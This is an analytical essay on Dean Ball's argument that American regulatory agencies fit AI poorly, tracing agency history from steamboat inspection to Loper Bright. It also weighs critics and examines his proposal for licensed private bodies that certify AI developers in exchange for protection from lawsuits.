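# Dean Ball's argument that the administrative state was built for an industrial age and may not suit AI

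## The American administrative state and Ball's account of its history

The administrative state is the body of government agencies that write, apply and enforce detailed rules under powers a legislature has given them. Dean W. Ball, an American writer on technology policy, argues that the United States adopted this way of governing as an experiment in the twentieth century, that the experiment has largely failed, and that artificial intelligence (AI) will require new institutions, many of them private. He has made the argument in parts across several essays since 2024, so any summary of the whole involves some inference.

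Ball came to AI from the think tanks of the American right. According to the *Biography* on his website, he earned a history degree in 2014, worked on state and local policy at the Manhattan Institute, ran the Calvin Coolidge Presidential Foundation and then managed a research programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution. He started his newsletter, *Hyperdimensional*, in January 2024 while still at Hoover. In 2025 he served in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, where he was the main staff drafter of America's AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's programme for AI. OpenAI then hired him to lead a new team, Strategic Futures, from 6 July 2026 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*). Before starting, he said in a podcast interview that he would keep an independent public voice as a writer (The Cognitive Revolution, *Dean Ball, on Joining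 OpenAI*).

### What an agency does

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), founded in 1970, is an example of how Congress hands decisions to agencies. In the Clean Air Act, Congress told the EPA to limit pollutants such as soot and ozone to levels that protect public health with an adequate margin of safety, and left the agency to choose the numbers. Lawyers call this delegation. Members of Congress lack the time and the knowledge of chemistry to set a limit for every pollutant, so they name a field and a goal and leave the rest to specialists.

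Next, the agency makes rules. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, it publishes a proposal, takes written comments from anyone, and then issues a final rule with an explanation. A valid rule is as binding as a statute. When the EPA orders coal-burning power stations to cut their smokestack emissions, every such station has to comply. The 1946 Act requires little more than this, but *The Administrative State in the Twenty-First Century* (Tushnet, Strauss and colleagues, 2021) describes how judges later made the procedure much more demanding. Courts began requiring agencies to publish the scientific data behind a proposal, answer significant comments, and open a new round of comments if the final rule differed too much from the proposal.

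The EPA also enforces the rules it writes. Its inspectors visit factories, and it can seek fines from violators and order them to stop. If a company disputes a penalty, an administrative law judge, who is an agency official, can hear the evidence and decide the case much as a court would. The agency therefore makes law, enforces it and judges disputes under it, three jobs that the Constitution assigns to separate branches. Opponents of federal agencies have complained about this since at least the 1930s.

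Federal courts review EPA rules last, deciding whether the agency stayed within the power Congress gave it and reasoned sensibly from the evidence. A power company may sue because a rule goes too far, and since about 1970 environmental groups have been able to sue because a rule does not go far enough. These groups sue often. Strauss counted 2,335 federal court appearances by the Sierra Club and the Audubon Society as of June 2020.

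### From the railroads to Loper Bright

Histories of the administrative state usually start in 1887, when Congress set up the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) to deal with railroads that charged some customers unfairly for freight. The Progressives, reformers who built on that example around the turn of the twentieth century, thought the older institutions could not cope. In their view, courts saw only random fragments of a larger problem because they acted only when somebody brought a case, and legislators acted late and without enough knowledge. The Progressives expected professional experts to spot problems early and solve them with science, a term they used broadly. They thought economists could calculate a "fair" return on investment and sociologists could remove the root causes of crime.

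More commissions followed, including the Federal Reserve in 1913 and the Federal Trade Commission in 1914. By 1920 the federal government had at least two dozen bodies with regulatory duties. Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal, his response to the Great Depression, added more, including the Securities and Exchange Commission (1934) for the stock market and the National Labor Relations Board (1935) for disputes between employers and unions. Conservatives attacked the new agencies as unconstitutional, lost in the Supreme Court, and then tried to constrain them through procedural rules. Roosevelt vetoed their first bill, which he saw as an attack on the New Deal. The eventual compromise was the Administrative Procedure Act, which Congress passed without opposition in 1946. Its core has barely changed since.

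Another wave of agencies came in the 1960s and 1970s, with the EPA and agencies for workplace safety, road safety and equal employment. Unlike the ICC, these agencies covered the whole economy. In the same years, economists were persuading Congress that some of the older commissions mainly protected the industries they were supposed to control. Congress abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had decided what routes airlines could fly, and in 1995 it abolished the ICC. Susan Dudley, in her essay for *The Administrative State in the Twenty-First Century*, counts this deregulation as one of four milestones in holding agencies to account, along with the 1946 Act, the duty to analyse a rule's effects in advance, and White House review of rules.

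For forty years, a case about the EPA set the rule for how far courts should trust an agency's reading of its own statute. The agency had read "stationary source" in the Clean Air Act to cover an entire plant, so a company could add a polluting unit if it cut emissions elsewhere on the site. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued. In *Chevron* (1984), the Supreme Court upheld the EPA's reading and established a two-step test. If Congress had clearly addressed the question, courts had to follow what it said. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, they had to accept any reasonable reading by the agency, even one they would not have chosen.

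On 28 June 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, holding that the 1946 Act requires judges to decide questions of law for themselves. The practical change may be limited. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) notes that the Court had not deferred to an agency under *Chevron* since 2016. Congress can still expressly grant an agency discretion, and judges may still give an agency's view some weight. The lower courts, however, had used *Chevron* until the ruling, and agencies may lose more often there.

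### "Largely failed"

*Welcome to Hyperdimensional* (Ball, 2024), the essay that opened Ball's newsletter five months before *Loper Bright*, covers this history in a few sentences. Ball writes that all institutional arrangements are experiments, and that the twentieth century's experiment took its inspiration from the New Deal, the Second World War and the Apollo programme. Its ideal, in his account, was a government that could do anything given enough resources, and that sat above society and the economy as the judge of what was safe and what was right. He grants that the experiment had its successes but concludes that it has "largely failed".

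The list is odd for a history of regulation because it leaves out the ICC and includes Apollo, an engineering project, and the war, a mobilisation of men and factories. Neither had much to do with notice-and-comment rulemaking. In this essay Ball criticises a belief in the all-competent state, which Americans put into practice in many places besides rule-writing agencies. A reader who wants to use his verdict against the EPA would still need to show that the failure of the belief means the agency failed too.

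Ball gives four reasons for the verdict, without figures. Government has a "bloated cost structure", its debt is unsustainable, and the public no longer holds its institutions in high regard. The fourth reason is that private firms have grown so capable that the state looks small beside them. They try to extend human lifespans and colonise Mars, and they command more capital and skill than the central planners of the last century ever had. His best example is the pandemic, when a few technology companies' cloud systems supported the sudden move of nearly all office work into people's homes. Ball says the companies managed this with no government help, oversight or planning.

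Federal debt is weak evidence against agencies, because most federal money goes to pensions, health care, defence and interest, and regulators spend very little of it. The pandemic example shows that the firms were strong, but it is weaker evidence about agencies, since none of them had the task of moving office workers home, and the internet that carried the work grew out of a network that the Defense Department had paid for. Cost is the more serious charge, but it has to be supported with numbers and weighed against what the money bought. Tushnet cites the dramatic improvement in the nation's air quality as a success that defenders of the administrative state ought to advertise. Ball allows for "important successes" but does not explain how he weighed them.

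Ball's account of public distrust draws on Martin Gurri, a former media analyst at the CIA. In his 2014 book *The Revolt of the Public*, Gurri predicted that a flood of online information, combined with failed wars and financial crises, would cost institutions their legitimacy, perhaps for decades, according to The Intercept (2019). The Washington Examiner's *The best analysis of 2021 is a book from 2014* describes the book's contrast between the top-down hierarchies of the twentieth century, which gained their reach from sheer size, and digital networks, whose members need no intermediary. Gurri speaks of "our industrial-age institutions" in *An Interview With Martin Gurri*, and the word "industrial" seems to have entered the argument through him. Ball's founding essay refers to the twentieth-century administrative state. Ball adds the worry that AI is arriving before society has adjusted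 to computers and the internet.

Gurri's theory explains why people stopped trusting government, but one of his own cases suggests that trust can fall even when government has not got worse. *Book Review*, an essay about Gurri's book on the blog Astral Codex Ten, retells his account of the *indignados*, the protesters who filled Spanish squares in 2011. Over the previous forty years, Spain had replaced a dictatorship with a democracy, and income per head had risen from about $6,000 to $32,000. Yet the protesters were certain that their government was among the most fraudulent in history. Ball partly concedes the point when he writes that the hypercompetent state "probably never truly existed" and was for some decades a plausible mirage. If so, part of what changed is that the public can now see failures that were always there. Those failures are a reason to want better government, but they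 do not show that agencies suited the technology of 1935 and do not suit today's.

Ball also thinks the state has atrophied, as do people who would draw the opposite lesson from it. In *The Secular Decline of the American State*, Sitaraman (2025) finds fifteen dynamics in politics, law, policy and society that push towards a weaker state, some of them decades old. The political scientist David Lewis surveyed thousands of federal executives in the summer of 2020. They had a low opinion of the administration at the time, but they also described low investment and thin capacity going back through governments of both parties. From outside, an agency that politicians have underfunded may look much like one that technology has overtaken. The underfunded agency needs money and staff, but Ball's essay gives readers no way to tell which kind they are looking at.

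*Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026), the opening post of his team's blog at OpenAI, covers a longer history than his 2024 essay. It describes the modern state as the outcome of centuries of bargaining among the owners of capital, the holders of political power and the people. Rulers had to bargain because they needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers. Machines might fill all three roles, and the people could then lose their bargaining power. Ball's worry in 2024 was that the state could not do what it promised, while his worry here is that it might become able to do a great deal without anyone's consent. He has not reconciled the two accounts, but they are compatible, since a government can be bad at building things and still be dangerous once it no longer needs its citizens. He does not claim to have a replacement ready. He told an audience at Harvard in October that "a positive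 vision for our institutional future" is missing, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

### Were agencies a product of industry?

Several historians and legal scholars reject the starting date of 1887, and Tushnet's introduction gathers their work. In 1996, William Novak documented vigorous regulation by the states long before the ICC. Jerry Mashaw then described what he called the lost one hundred years of federal administrative law. He found scattered but recurring schemes, from the early republic onwards, that looked almost exactly like what the Progressives later celebrated. Nicholas Parrillo found evidence of broad delegated power in a federal tax on private real estate in the 1790s.

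Steamboats are the clearest case. Their boilers exploded and killed many passengers. An Act of 1838 required owners to take safety measures and hold a licence from the Treasury Department, with inspections twice a year by engineers whom federal judges appointed. This proved inadequate, so in 1852 Congress created a Steamboat Inspection Service under nine regional inspectors, whom the president chose, and gave it the power to adopt regulations. A law of 1871 added a central office and strengthened that power. The service was issuing licences, making rules and deciding cases, as the EPA does now, decades before the federal government regulated freight rates.

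This weakens the simplest version of the argument, which holds that agencies belong to the factory age and should end with it. Agencies are older than that, and they regulated boilers, then freight rates, then smokestacks, through several complete changes of technology. Their survival also poses a problem for Ball's wider idea that institutions depend on the tools of their time.

Ball could reply that the steamboat was itself a new and dangerous machine, and that Congress responded with a new kind of office, much as he would expect. His essay also traces the growth of government to early modern Europe rather than to railroads, arguing that better ships brought long-distance commerce, which required common measures and central record-keeping. The real-estate tax is harder for him to explain, since no invention prompted it. And a thesis broad enough to cover sailing ships and steamboats as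 well as railroads is little help in predicting which institutions AI will make obsolete, or when.

Ball's claim about the twentieth century is narrower and holds up better. The first serious count of federal civilian employees, in 1816, found 4,837. There were about 691,000 in 1920 and more than two million today. Those totals include far more than regulators, but nobody in 1852 imagined that the federal government should supervise the safety of every workplace or set the returns of whole industries. Mashaw's inspectors oversaw only one kind of boat. The ambition that Ball calls a failed experiment was new, and older precedents for its legal form do not show that the experiment succeeded.

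Ball's argument also loses little on constitutional grounds, where the dates matter most to lawyers, if agencies are older than 1887. Critics can say that the Constitution never provided for agencies if they were new that year, but the objection weakens if they go back to the founding generation. The question then becomes one of policy, which is how Ball's founding essay already treats it, arguing from how well government performs.

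Tushnet thinks the administrative state is perhaps now in the position that courts and legislatures were in during the 1880s, with new problems arriving faster than old institutions can handle them. The possible responses he lists include adequate funding and modest legal repairs, as well as more radical changes. The Steamboat Inspection Service supports the case for repair, because Congress fixed it twice without abandoning it, although this took thirty-three years.

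## Why Ball thinks agencies are a poor fit for AI

Congress needed thirty-three years to get steamboat inspection right. Ball expects AI to leave institutions much less time, and he doubts that a repaired agency is the right thing to reach for first. His reasons come mainly from two essays in his newsletter. In Hyperdimensional's *On Private Governance*, from early 2025, he explains why he distrusts government rules for AI. Ball (2025), in *The Future and Its Friends*, writes more generally about what new technology does to institutions. Put together, the argument has five premises:

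1. Institutions are technologically contingent: their form depends on what the tools of the time make easy or hard. Ball says so in both essays.
2. AI changes what is easy and hard as much as industrial machinery did, so it will change the best way to organise people. Ball gives the fullest version in the October essay.
3. Regulatory agencies are large organisations too, so AI will change their best form as well. This comes from *On Private Governance*, as do the remaining premises.
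4. Nobody yet knows how to define or measure what rules for AI should secure.
5. Government is slow and rigid, partly on purpose, because it can imprison people and seize their property.

### Cake factories and railroads

Ball uses the economist Douglass North's definition of institutions as the constraints people devise to structure their dealings with one another. In this sense, Congress is the people who work in the Capitol, with their rules, habits and rituals. Those habits rest on rarely stated assumptions about what is possible. Ball gave an example in a December 2025 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, saying that federal workplace-safety rules require a person to carry out certain site inspections, although drones could now do them for much less. Whoever wrote those rules presumably took for granted that only a person could inspect a building site.

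His longer illustration compares scientific laboratories to kitchens. A cook who wanted to sell a thousand cakes a day would build a factory, with industrial ovens, wholesale flour and jobs that no kitchen has, such as cleaning the batter vat. He wouldn't equip a thousand home kitchens and hire a thousand people to follow his recipe. Ball thinks today's laboratories resemble those thousand kitchens, with individual scientists analysing samples one at a time, for individual papers, on individual grants. If robots and AI agents could run millions of experiments in parallel, making many copies of today's laboratory would waste most of the advantage.

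Ball's example of a technology that changed organisations in this way is the railroad. A workshop owner could watch everybody in the workshop, but nobody could watch a line hundreds of miles long, so the railroads hired professional managers and built larger bureaucracies to run them. Ball traces the modern managerial corporation to this change and expects AI to reshape firms again. Regulatory agencies are also large institutions, he notes, and AI may alter their best size, structure and techniques. An agency writing rules for AI would be regulating companies as they reorganise, while the best way to organise the agency itself was also changing.

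The first premise is weak because it doesn't establish how much any particular institution depends on its tools. Juries, for example, have survived both the railroad and the computer. Agencies might resemble juries or the thousand kitchens, and we can't tell which from a general truth about institutions.

The idea that AI will change organisations as much as machinery did is still a forecast. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* that even artificial general intelligence would not necessarily produce a bureaucracy without people. Ball himself acknowledged at Harvard in October 2026, The Harvard Crimson reports, that people who expect machines to take over would once have predicted far more joblessness from AI as capable as today's. If this means employers are absorbing AI slowly, agencies may have longer to adapt than the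 railroad comparison suggests.

### Could agencies absorb AI?

In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), Nicholas Caputo, who teaches at Johns Hopkins University, agrees with Ball that technology shapes government, though he is much more hopeful about agencies. He is arguing against the Supreme Court's recent rulings rather than Ball, but his history is directly relevant to the claim that AI will change what agencies should look like.

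Ball's argument starts with railroads. In August 1871 a speeding locomotive hit a standing passenger train at Revere, near Boston, and killed twenty-nine people. The railroad was liable for negligence, but investigators found that it had broken no law. American track grew from 9,000 miles in 1850 to 166,000 in 1890, and neither courts nor legislatures understood the business well enough to supervise it, so expert commissions took over. Judges could not check the commissions' economics, so they learned to check procedure instead, asking whether the agency had held a hearing and had evidence for its decision.

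Caputo calls this arrangement a settlement and describes two more. One followed the Depression. The Social Security Administration used punch cards to register 26 million workers in four months, and Congress later passed the Administrative Procedure Act. The other came with computers and complex environmental science and produced *Chevron*. All three were responses to what he calls the capability-accountability trap. Government has to become more technical to deal with new technology, and then the judges, legislators and voters who are supposed to control it can no longer follow what it does.

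Agencies survived each shock, which counts against the idea that a new technology makes them obsolete. But they also came out with more procedure each time, which supports Ball's argument. Caputo notes that when the EPA recently changed a single number, its limit on fine soot, the agency took three years, processed 700,000 comments and published a 200-page explanation.

Ball thinks AI could ease this problem because it can read records, while earlier tools mostly produced more of them for experts to read. A judge could use AI to find the assumption a rule depends on. Under his proposals, agencies would keep a file on each AI system they use, covering its purpose, tests and versions. If a change to a system amounted to a change in the rule, the agency would have to repeat the public procedure. Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems properly.

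In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, a reply to an earlier essay by Caputo, the economist James Broughel (2026) doubts that better tools will produce better decisions. He argues that officials' incentives hold government back more than any shortage of information does. An agency could reach decisions as it does now and use AI to write more convincing justifications, which Broughel calls "scrutability theater". He also expects easily produced AI comments to bury the useful ones. According to New York's attorney general, nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on the repeal of net neutrality in 2017, before generative AI, were fabricated.

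In a note published with Broughel's essay, Caputo replied that Congress, courts and the public could use AI to examine agencies, though he agreed that legal reforms would probably be necessary too. Neither man has much evidence yet. Federal agencies have reported more than 3,600 uses of AI, but that count does not measure whether outsiders understand the resulting decisions any better.

### Goals that nobody can measure

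As his fourth premise, Ball wrote in early 2025 that nobody knew how to formally evaluate whether an AI system is safe or reliable. People agreed that there should be "humans in the loop" without much idea of what this would mean in practice. He thinks we should generally avoid using government to pursue objectives we cannot define.

Ball gave 80,000 Hours an example. Developers want AI that learns new skills on the job, and they might achieve this by giving a model an enormous working memory. Ball thinks governing such a model would be much like governing today's models. Developers might instead find a way for the model to keep rewriting its own weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A safety test would then describe an earlier version of the model. Ball does not want to write rules that assume either outcome, because regulation creates "path dependency", meaning that people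 build around a rule and it becomes hard to undo.

Ball supports preparing for some threats in advance. He approves of the federal standards for encryption that can withstand quantum computers because the threat and the remedy are both clear, even though no quantum computer yet threatens ordinary users. He considers biosecurity and cybersecurity fairly similar cases.

Ball's premise, as he first stated it, faces two objections. First, Congress has often given agencies goals that it could not define, such as the Clean Air Act's "adequate margin of safety". The EPA could at least measure soot, so Ball's argument depends on what agencies can measure. Second, some dangers from AI are specific enough to test for. In March 2025 Ball himself called it vitally important to assess models for catastrophic risks, which makes sense only if the testers have some idea what they are looking for.

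His own analogy in *On Private Governance* has a similar weakness. He compares much of AI policy to a debate about environmental permits aboard a spaceship heading for Mars, whose crew have not yet worked out how to get food and water. A reader commented that environmental rules would become urgent if somebody planned to pour toxic chemicals into the colony's water. Some proposed AI rules are also meant to keep people alive, so comparing them to permits understates their importance.

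Waiting also has drawbacks. Rob Wiblin, who conducted the 80,000 Hours interview, suggested passing rules early and revising them as their effects became clear. In *The Silent Consensus*, an essay adapted from the Harvard lecture, Ball (2026) expects much of AI policy to be made amid overlapping emergencies. This forecast strengthens Wiblin's case, because an emergency is a bad time to work out what one wants from a rule.

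### Drug approval and bank supervision

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the agency people most often propose to copy. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examined the idea in *An FDA for AI?* before Ball wrote the essays discussed here. Under approval regulation, as they define it, a firm must test a product before taking a further step, such as selling it, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether to allow that step.

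This works for drugs because regulators have an identifiable thing to regulate, the molecule, and know most of what can go wrong and where to look. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, and doctors have good statistics on liver damage. Clinical trials and sales of new medicines are also hard to hide. Frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose models, meets these conditions poorly. It is difficult to say what the product is, many parties share in developing and using it, and some possible harms are so unfamiliar that nobody can estimate their probability. Carpenter and Ezell support Ball up to this point.

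Carpenter and Ezell still think the FDA offers some lessons for AI. Governments can require tests without having the power to veto a product, and a federal advisory committee has proposed copying the FDA's system for reporting harmful events after a product is on sale. The FDA also has leverage because drug companies earn most from their newest products and so want to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge the next one. AI developers also depend on new releases, so they might behave the same way. Carpenter and Ezell recommend learning from other kinds of AI regulation and from better tests before settling on approval regulation. They add that approval regulation commonly operates alongside lawsuits and industry standards, so choosing one does not rule out the others.

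Ball prefers to compare AI oversight with bank supervision, which he told 80,000 Hours is "quite analogous" to what AI may need. He singled out the "matter requiring attention", a confidential warning that a supervisor gives a bank after studying its operations and finding something that breaks no rule but could get out of hand. The supervisor checks again some months later. This approach suits a technology nobody can yet measure well, because the supervisor keeps watching the business as it changes and does not need a complete list of dangers in advance. Drug approval, by contrast, ends in a yes or no about a particular product.

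The comparison is awkward for Ball's wider case because American bank supervisors work for government agencies. He would give the equivalent job in AI to private bodies under public oversight. But if an agency can already supervise by conversation and follow-up, his fourth premise counts against detailed rulemaking rather than against agencies themselves, and he needs another reason to keep them out of the work.

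### Slow on purpose

Ball thinks good rules for AI will need frequent revision and will differ between industries. He does not associate government with that kind of flexibility, and he is glad that government's flexibility is limited. He thinks people should be able to predict what the law forbids, and that a body that can jail them, take their property or even kill them should not have sweeping power to change the rules as it goes along. He worries less about a supervisor with wide discretion if it cannot send anyone to prison.

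Brookings' *As technology races forward* (2024) starts from a similar complaint, granting that "old-fashioned industrial-era regulation may not be the answer" for intelligent machines. The commentary predates Ball's essay on private governance and does not mention him. But it describes agencies as the agile part of government, because their broad mandates let them apply an old statute to a new technology without waiting for legislators, who struggle to pass even a budget. It argues that when the Supreme Court weakens agencies, AI companies and their investors make the decisions instead, much as social media companies once made the rules for everyone else.

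Brookings is right that agencies can move faster than Congress, but three years for one soot limit is slow by the standards of AI. Ball's explanation for the delay is also incomplete, because much of the delay comes from procedure that judges added after 1946. Congress could remove some of that procedure without giving anyone new power to imprison people. Ball's premise shows why government should not change the rules overnight, but it doesn't show that changes must take years.

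### Must change, wrong tool, or on the way out

The premises support three conclusions of very different strength.

The safest conclusion is that agencies must change. It follows from premises 1 to 3, which are that institutions depend on their tools, that AI makes a great many things easy, and that agencies are large organisations. Caputo would agree, as would many people who want more regulation, because the conclusion leaves open whether private bodies should take over.

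Ball's conclusion that agencies are the wrong first tool for AI rests mostly on the difficulty of measurement and the rigidity of government (premises 4 and 5). On this argument, an institution that struggles to revise its rules should not write rules for something nobody understands. Ball also argues that interest groups would capture a central AI regulator. He told 80,000 Hours that teachers' unions, actors and therapists would try to turn an office meant for catastrophic risks into a means of protecting their jobs. The conclusion also depends on how private bodies compare with agencies, since they could turn out to be worse. It is temporary as well, since Ball wrote that America should "for now" rely on private governance at least as much as on government rules, and the case weakens as measurement improves.

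Ball's forecast that new institutions will displace old ones is the part of his argument that needs the most support and has the least. He expects both reform and replacement, with some new institutions layered on top of the old and others outcompeting them, "sometimes viciously". The October essay is about institutions in general and names no regulatory agency. Competition is also a poor description of how agencies end. A business that loses its customers closes, but an agency continues until Congress abolishes it, and the Interstate Commerce Commission lasted 108 years. Ball knows that politics can preserve an institution that technology has overtaken, and his greatest worry in that essay is that people who fear change will encase today's institutions "in amber".

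### The bureaucracy as a check on power

Ball's argument so far treats a large human bureaucracy mostly as a limitation, but *Where We Are Headed* (Ball, 2025) gives a reason to value it. When a chief executive orders a change today, the order passes down through layers of managers. At each layer, someone may misunderstand it, or dislike it and carry it out half-heartedly. AI agents would do as they were told, thousands or millions of them at once. Ball noted that this technology was arriving as Donald Trump's Republican Party was promoting the "unitary executive", the theory that the president has complete control over the powers of the executive branch. By the end of Trump's term, he wrote, such control might be "more possible than anyone ever imagined".

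Alan Rozenshtein (2025), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, took up the subject that October in a lecture, *The Unitary Artificial Executive*. He told the newsletter Executive Functions that he was thinking of the AI of the next three to five years, not superintelligence, and that even this could massively increase the president's control. The law has since moved toward greater presidential control too. Caputo recounts that on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had allowed Congress to protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president.

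Suppose a president wants tax inspectors to harass the other party's donors. Hundreds of officials would have to select the targets, open the files and send the letters. Some may refuse, resign, delay the work or tell a journalist, and a president who expects this may never give the order. None of these officials has a formal veto, but they have some power over what the government does because the president needs their work. If AI agents did the work and obeyed every instruction, only the courts, Congress and elections could stop the president, and all of them usually act later.

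By August 2026, the concern that rulers might no longer need people had become central to Ball's work at OpenAI. He included officials among those people, since the bureaucracy "could be largely automated", and warned that people might keep voting and still lose their influence. A year and a half earlier, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) had argued more generally that states have served human interests only because they needed human participation.

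In December 2025, Ball told 80,000 Hours that he hoped to "automate the massive technocracy" and leave a much smaller government, closer to that of the eighteenth century, in which people at the top made the political decisions. That hope is hard to reconcile with his warning eight months later about nearly the same arrangement. He recognized the danger in the 80,000 Hours interview, where he described a dark future in which AI does most of the thinking while a few people at the top of government fight among themselves. But he did not explain what would keep the hopeful version from turning into the dark one.

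The worry fits his fifth premise, which already treats the slowness of government as a protection, better than it fits his founding essay's complaint about government's bloated costs, because some of that money pays for people who can refuse. Not all friction is worth keeping, since some delays, such as a permit office taking four years to answer a letter, don't protect anyone from tyranny, and delay can also frustrate policies that voters chose. LawAI's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* grants that reasonable people disagree about how far bureaucratic friction is a proper check on a president, but notes that American government has always relied on internal checks. Anyone who wants to automate an agency would have to work out which of its delays restrain power, and Ball has not yet offered a way to do that.

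At Harvard, Ball said that he despised the "silent consensus" in his industry that machines will inevitably run companies and governments. But he also admitted that if autonomous AI companies began to beat human ones, "many foundational tenets of liberalism may well have to go out the window". A year earlier he had looked forward to new institutions outcompeting the old, but the institutions that win might not need people.

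## Private governance in place of agency rules

Ball wants private bodies to do much of the work that other people would give to an AI agency. In the Hyperdimensional essay *On Private Governance*, he defines governing as setting and enforcing rules for the use of systems and resources, settling disputes about those rules and holding rule-breakers to account. His definition of private governance includes all such activity outside formal government, including in families, financial markets and insurance. For example, an insurer that refuses to cover a warehouse without sprinklers has in effect made a fire rule, though insurers are themselves heavily regulated.

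Ball would bring in people from outside the industry, let several private bodies compete or divide the work, and have government oversee them. This differs from self-regulation, in which a company writes its own safety policy, checks its own compliance and answers to nobody else. Developers would still face published standards, inspections and penalties.

Ball expects the first rules for AI to be wrong. He would rather find the mistakes by having private bodies try several sets of rules at once than by writing one set into law, and private bodies can drop a bad rule quickly. He accepts their moving that fast because, unlike government, they cannot imprison anyone or seize property. Government can later adopt the rules that work, as it has often done in American history.

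Ball concedes that private governance requires the public to trust AI companies, their investors and the researchers around them to help govern their own field. He admits that this gives them a great deal of power, but calls it "a risk worth taking" and wants transparency rules and public oversight to contain it.

### From licence to lawsuit

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, turned the idea into a scheme that Congress or a state could enact. The legislature would create a commission, which in the federal version would include officials such as the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology and outside members whom Congress and the president appoint. The commission would license private bodies, preferably several, that have shown technical skill and independence from the industry. It would have no general power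 to make rules.

Under Ball's proposal, each private body would publish safety and security standards, certify the developers that meet them, and audit each developer once a year. The standards might, for example, require a developer to watch for criminal requests or make its safeguards harder to bypass. The body would examine the whole company, including models that only employees use, because developers change their models almost weekly and a certificate for one version would soon be out of date.

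Developers choose whether to join. Those that join receive a safe harbour from tort liability (the duty to compensate people one has wrongfully harmed) when somebody else misuses their models. The safe harbour does not cover harm from a developer's own use of its models, or claims under statutes such as civil-rights law. It also does not protect a developer that has been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

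If the private body finds that a developer has broken the standards and withdraws its certificate, the developer loses its protection. The commission periodically audits the private bodies and can revoke the licence of one that has been negligent, for instance by ignoring violations. Every developer that body certified then loses its protection too.

Suppose a developer called Larkspur is deciding whether to join (the company and all figures are invented). Its lawyers estimate a 5 per cent chance each year of losing a misuse case that would cost $600 million, an expected cost of $30 million a year. Certification, including audit fees and extra safety work, would cost $20 million. Larkspur joins and passes its audit in March. In September a user tricks its model into phoning pensioners in the voices of their grandchildren, and 2,000 of them lose a total of $50 million. They sue the user and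 Larkspur.

Without a certificate, Larkspur would have to defend itself against the claim that it had not taken reasonable care. A certificate lets it have that claim dismissed even if it was somewhat careless, which leaves the victims to sue the user, who has probably spent the money. The victims can still win against Larkspur if they show, for example, that its executives turned off fraud monitoring to save money and told the auditor it was running.

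Ball regards decisions like Larkspur's as a market test of his scheme against ordinary lawsuits, but the test measures what developers prefer. Larkspur joined because certification was cheaper than the lawsuits it expected, which does not show that the public is safer. Its decision also depends on the law. Ball points out that a telephone company does not pay for frauds its customers commit by phone. If courts treated AI developers the same way, Larkspur would have little reason to pay for certification.

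The pensioners never agreed to this arrangement. The state gives the private body the power to decide, by issuing a certificate, whether people like them can recover their savings, though the body cannot imprison anyone. Ball mentions the federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which pays injured people without an ordinary lawsuit. His own proposal includes no such fund, though one would answer much of this objection.

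### Choosing a lenient regulator

Ball asks why regulation should be a government monopoly when Americans distrust monopolies in almost everything else. He thinks competition would stop rules from growing more complex and expensive. It would also let specialists set up governance bodies for particular kinds of developer, such as those that release their models for anyone to download and cannot monitor how people use them.

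But Larkspur has chosen its own inspector, and a private body that needs customers may attract them by setting looser standards. Before the 2008 financial crisis, bond issuers paid the credit-rating agencies that gave high ratings to many of their bad mortgage bonds.

Under Ball's proposal, if a private body loses its licence for negligence, all the companies it certifies lose their protection from lawsuits. This gives an AI company a reason to avoid a lax certifier, since a disaster at a rival with the same certifier could expose it to lawsuits too. Ball calls this a blunt instrument, and a commission might overlook the negligence rather than use it. With only three private bodies, revoking one licence could strip protection from a third of the industry because of one company's failure. Smaller penalties, such as a fine or a ban on taking new customers, would be easier to impose.

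Leniency would also be hard to detect. Ball's commission would know no better than an agency how to measure an AI system's safety. It could check that a private body had carried out the audits it promised, but it would struggle to tell whether they made anyone safer. Ball expects competition to reveal the best approach, but developers can compare certifiers' prices immediately, while evidence about safety may emerge only after someone has been hurt. He suggests that lawmakers could eventually judge the private bodies by how many harmful incidents their customers' models cause. That would work for common frauds but badly for catastrophes, because they are rare.

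The certifiers would need people who understand frontier models, and many of those people have worked for the companies that build them or own shares in those companies. Ball would consider making staff sell such shares or capping the proportion of employees who come from the industry. The Frontier Model Forum, his own example of a trusted go-between through which companies exchange safety information, also has this conflict of interest because leading developers founded it.

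### Who sets the goals

Much of the design comes from Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who published their first version in 2019. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) describes two problems. Governments lack the technical ability to turn legal requirements into engineering ones. If they leave the job to industry, companies end up making choices that ought to belong to voters, such as how much health risk to accept in return for greater efficiency. Hadfield and Clark call this the democratic deficit.

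In the proposed regulatory market, the government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions for banks or a reasonably low accident rate for self-driving cars. Licensed private regulators compete to find ways of achieving those outcomes, and the government checks their results. Companies must have a regulator, but they can choose which one and switch.

In Ball's scheme, elected politicians decide what kinds of harm to prevent, mainly physical injury and loss of property, and choose some of the commission's members. The private bodies decide how much safety is enough. If Larkspur's certifier decided that stopping 90 per cent of fraudulent requests was enough, the commission could not write a stricter rule. It could only question the certifier's competence or threaten to revoke its licence. A voter who thought 90 per cent was too low would have to ask the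 legislature to change the law.

Ball leaves this decision to private bodies because he thinks nobody can yet define the goals. But government can state a goal, such as a "reasonably low" accident rate, before anyone has an exact measure of it. Somebody then has to decide what "reasonably low" means. Hadfield and Clark give the last word to officials who answer to voters, which seems better than leaving it to private bodies.

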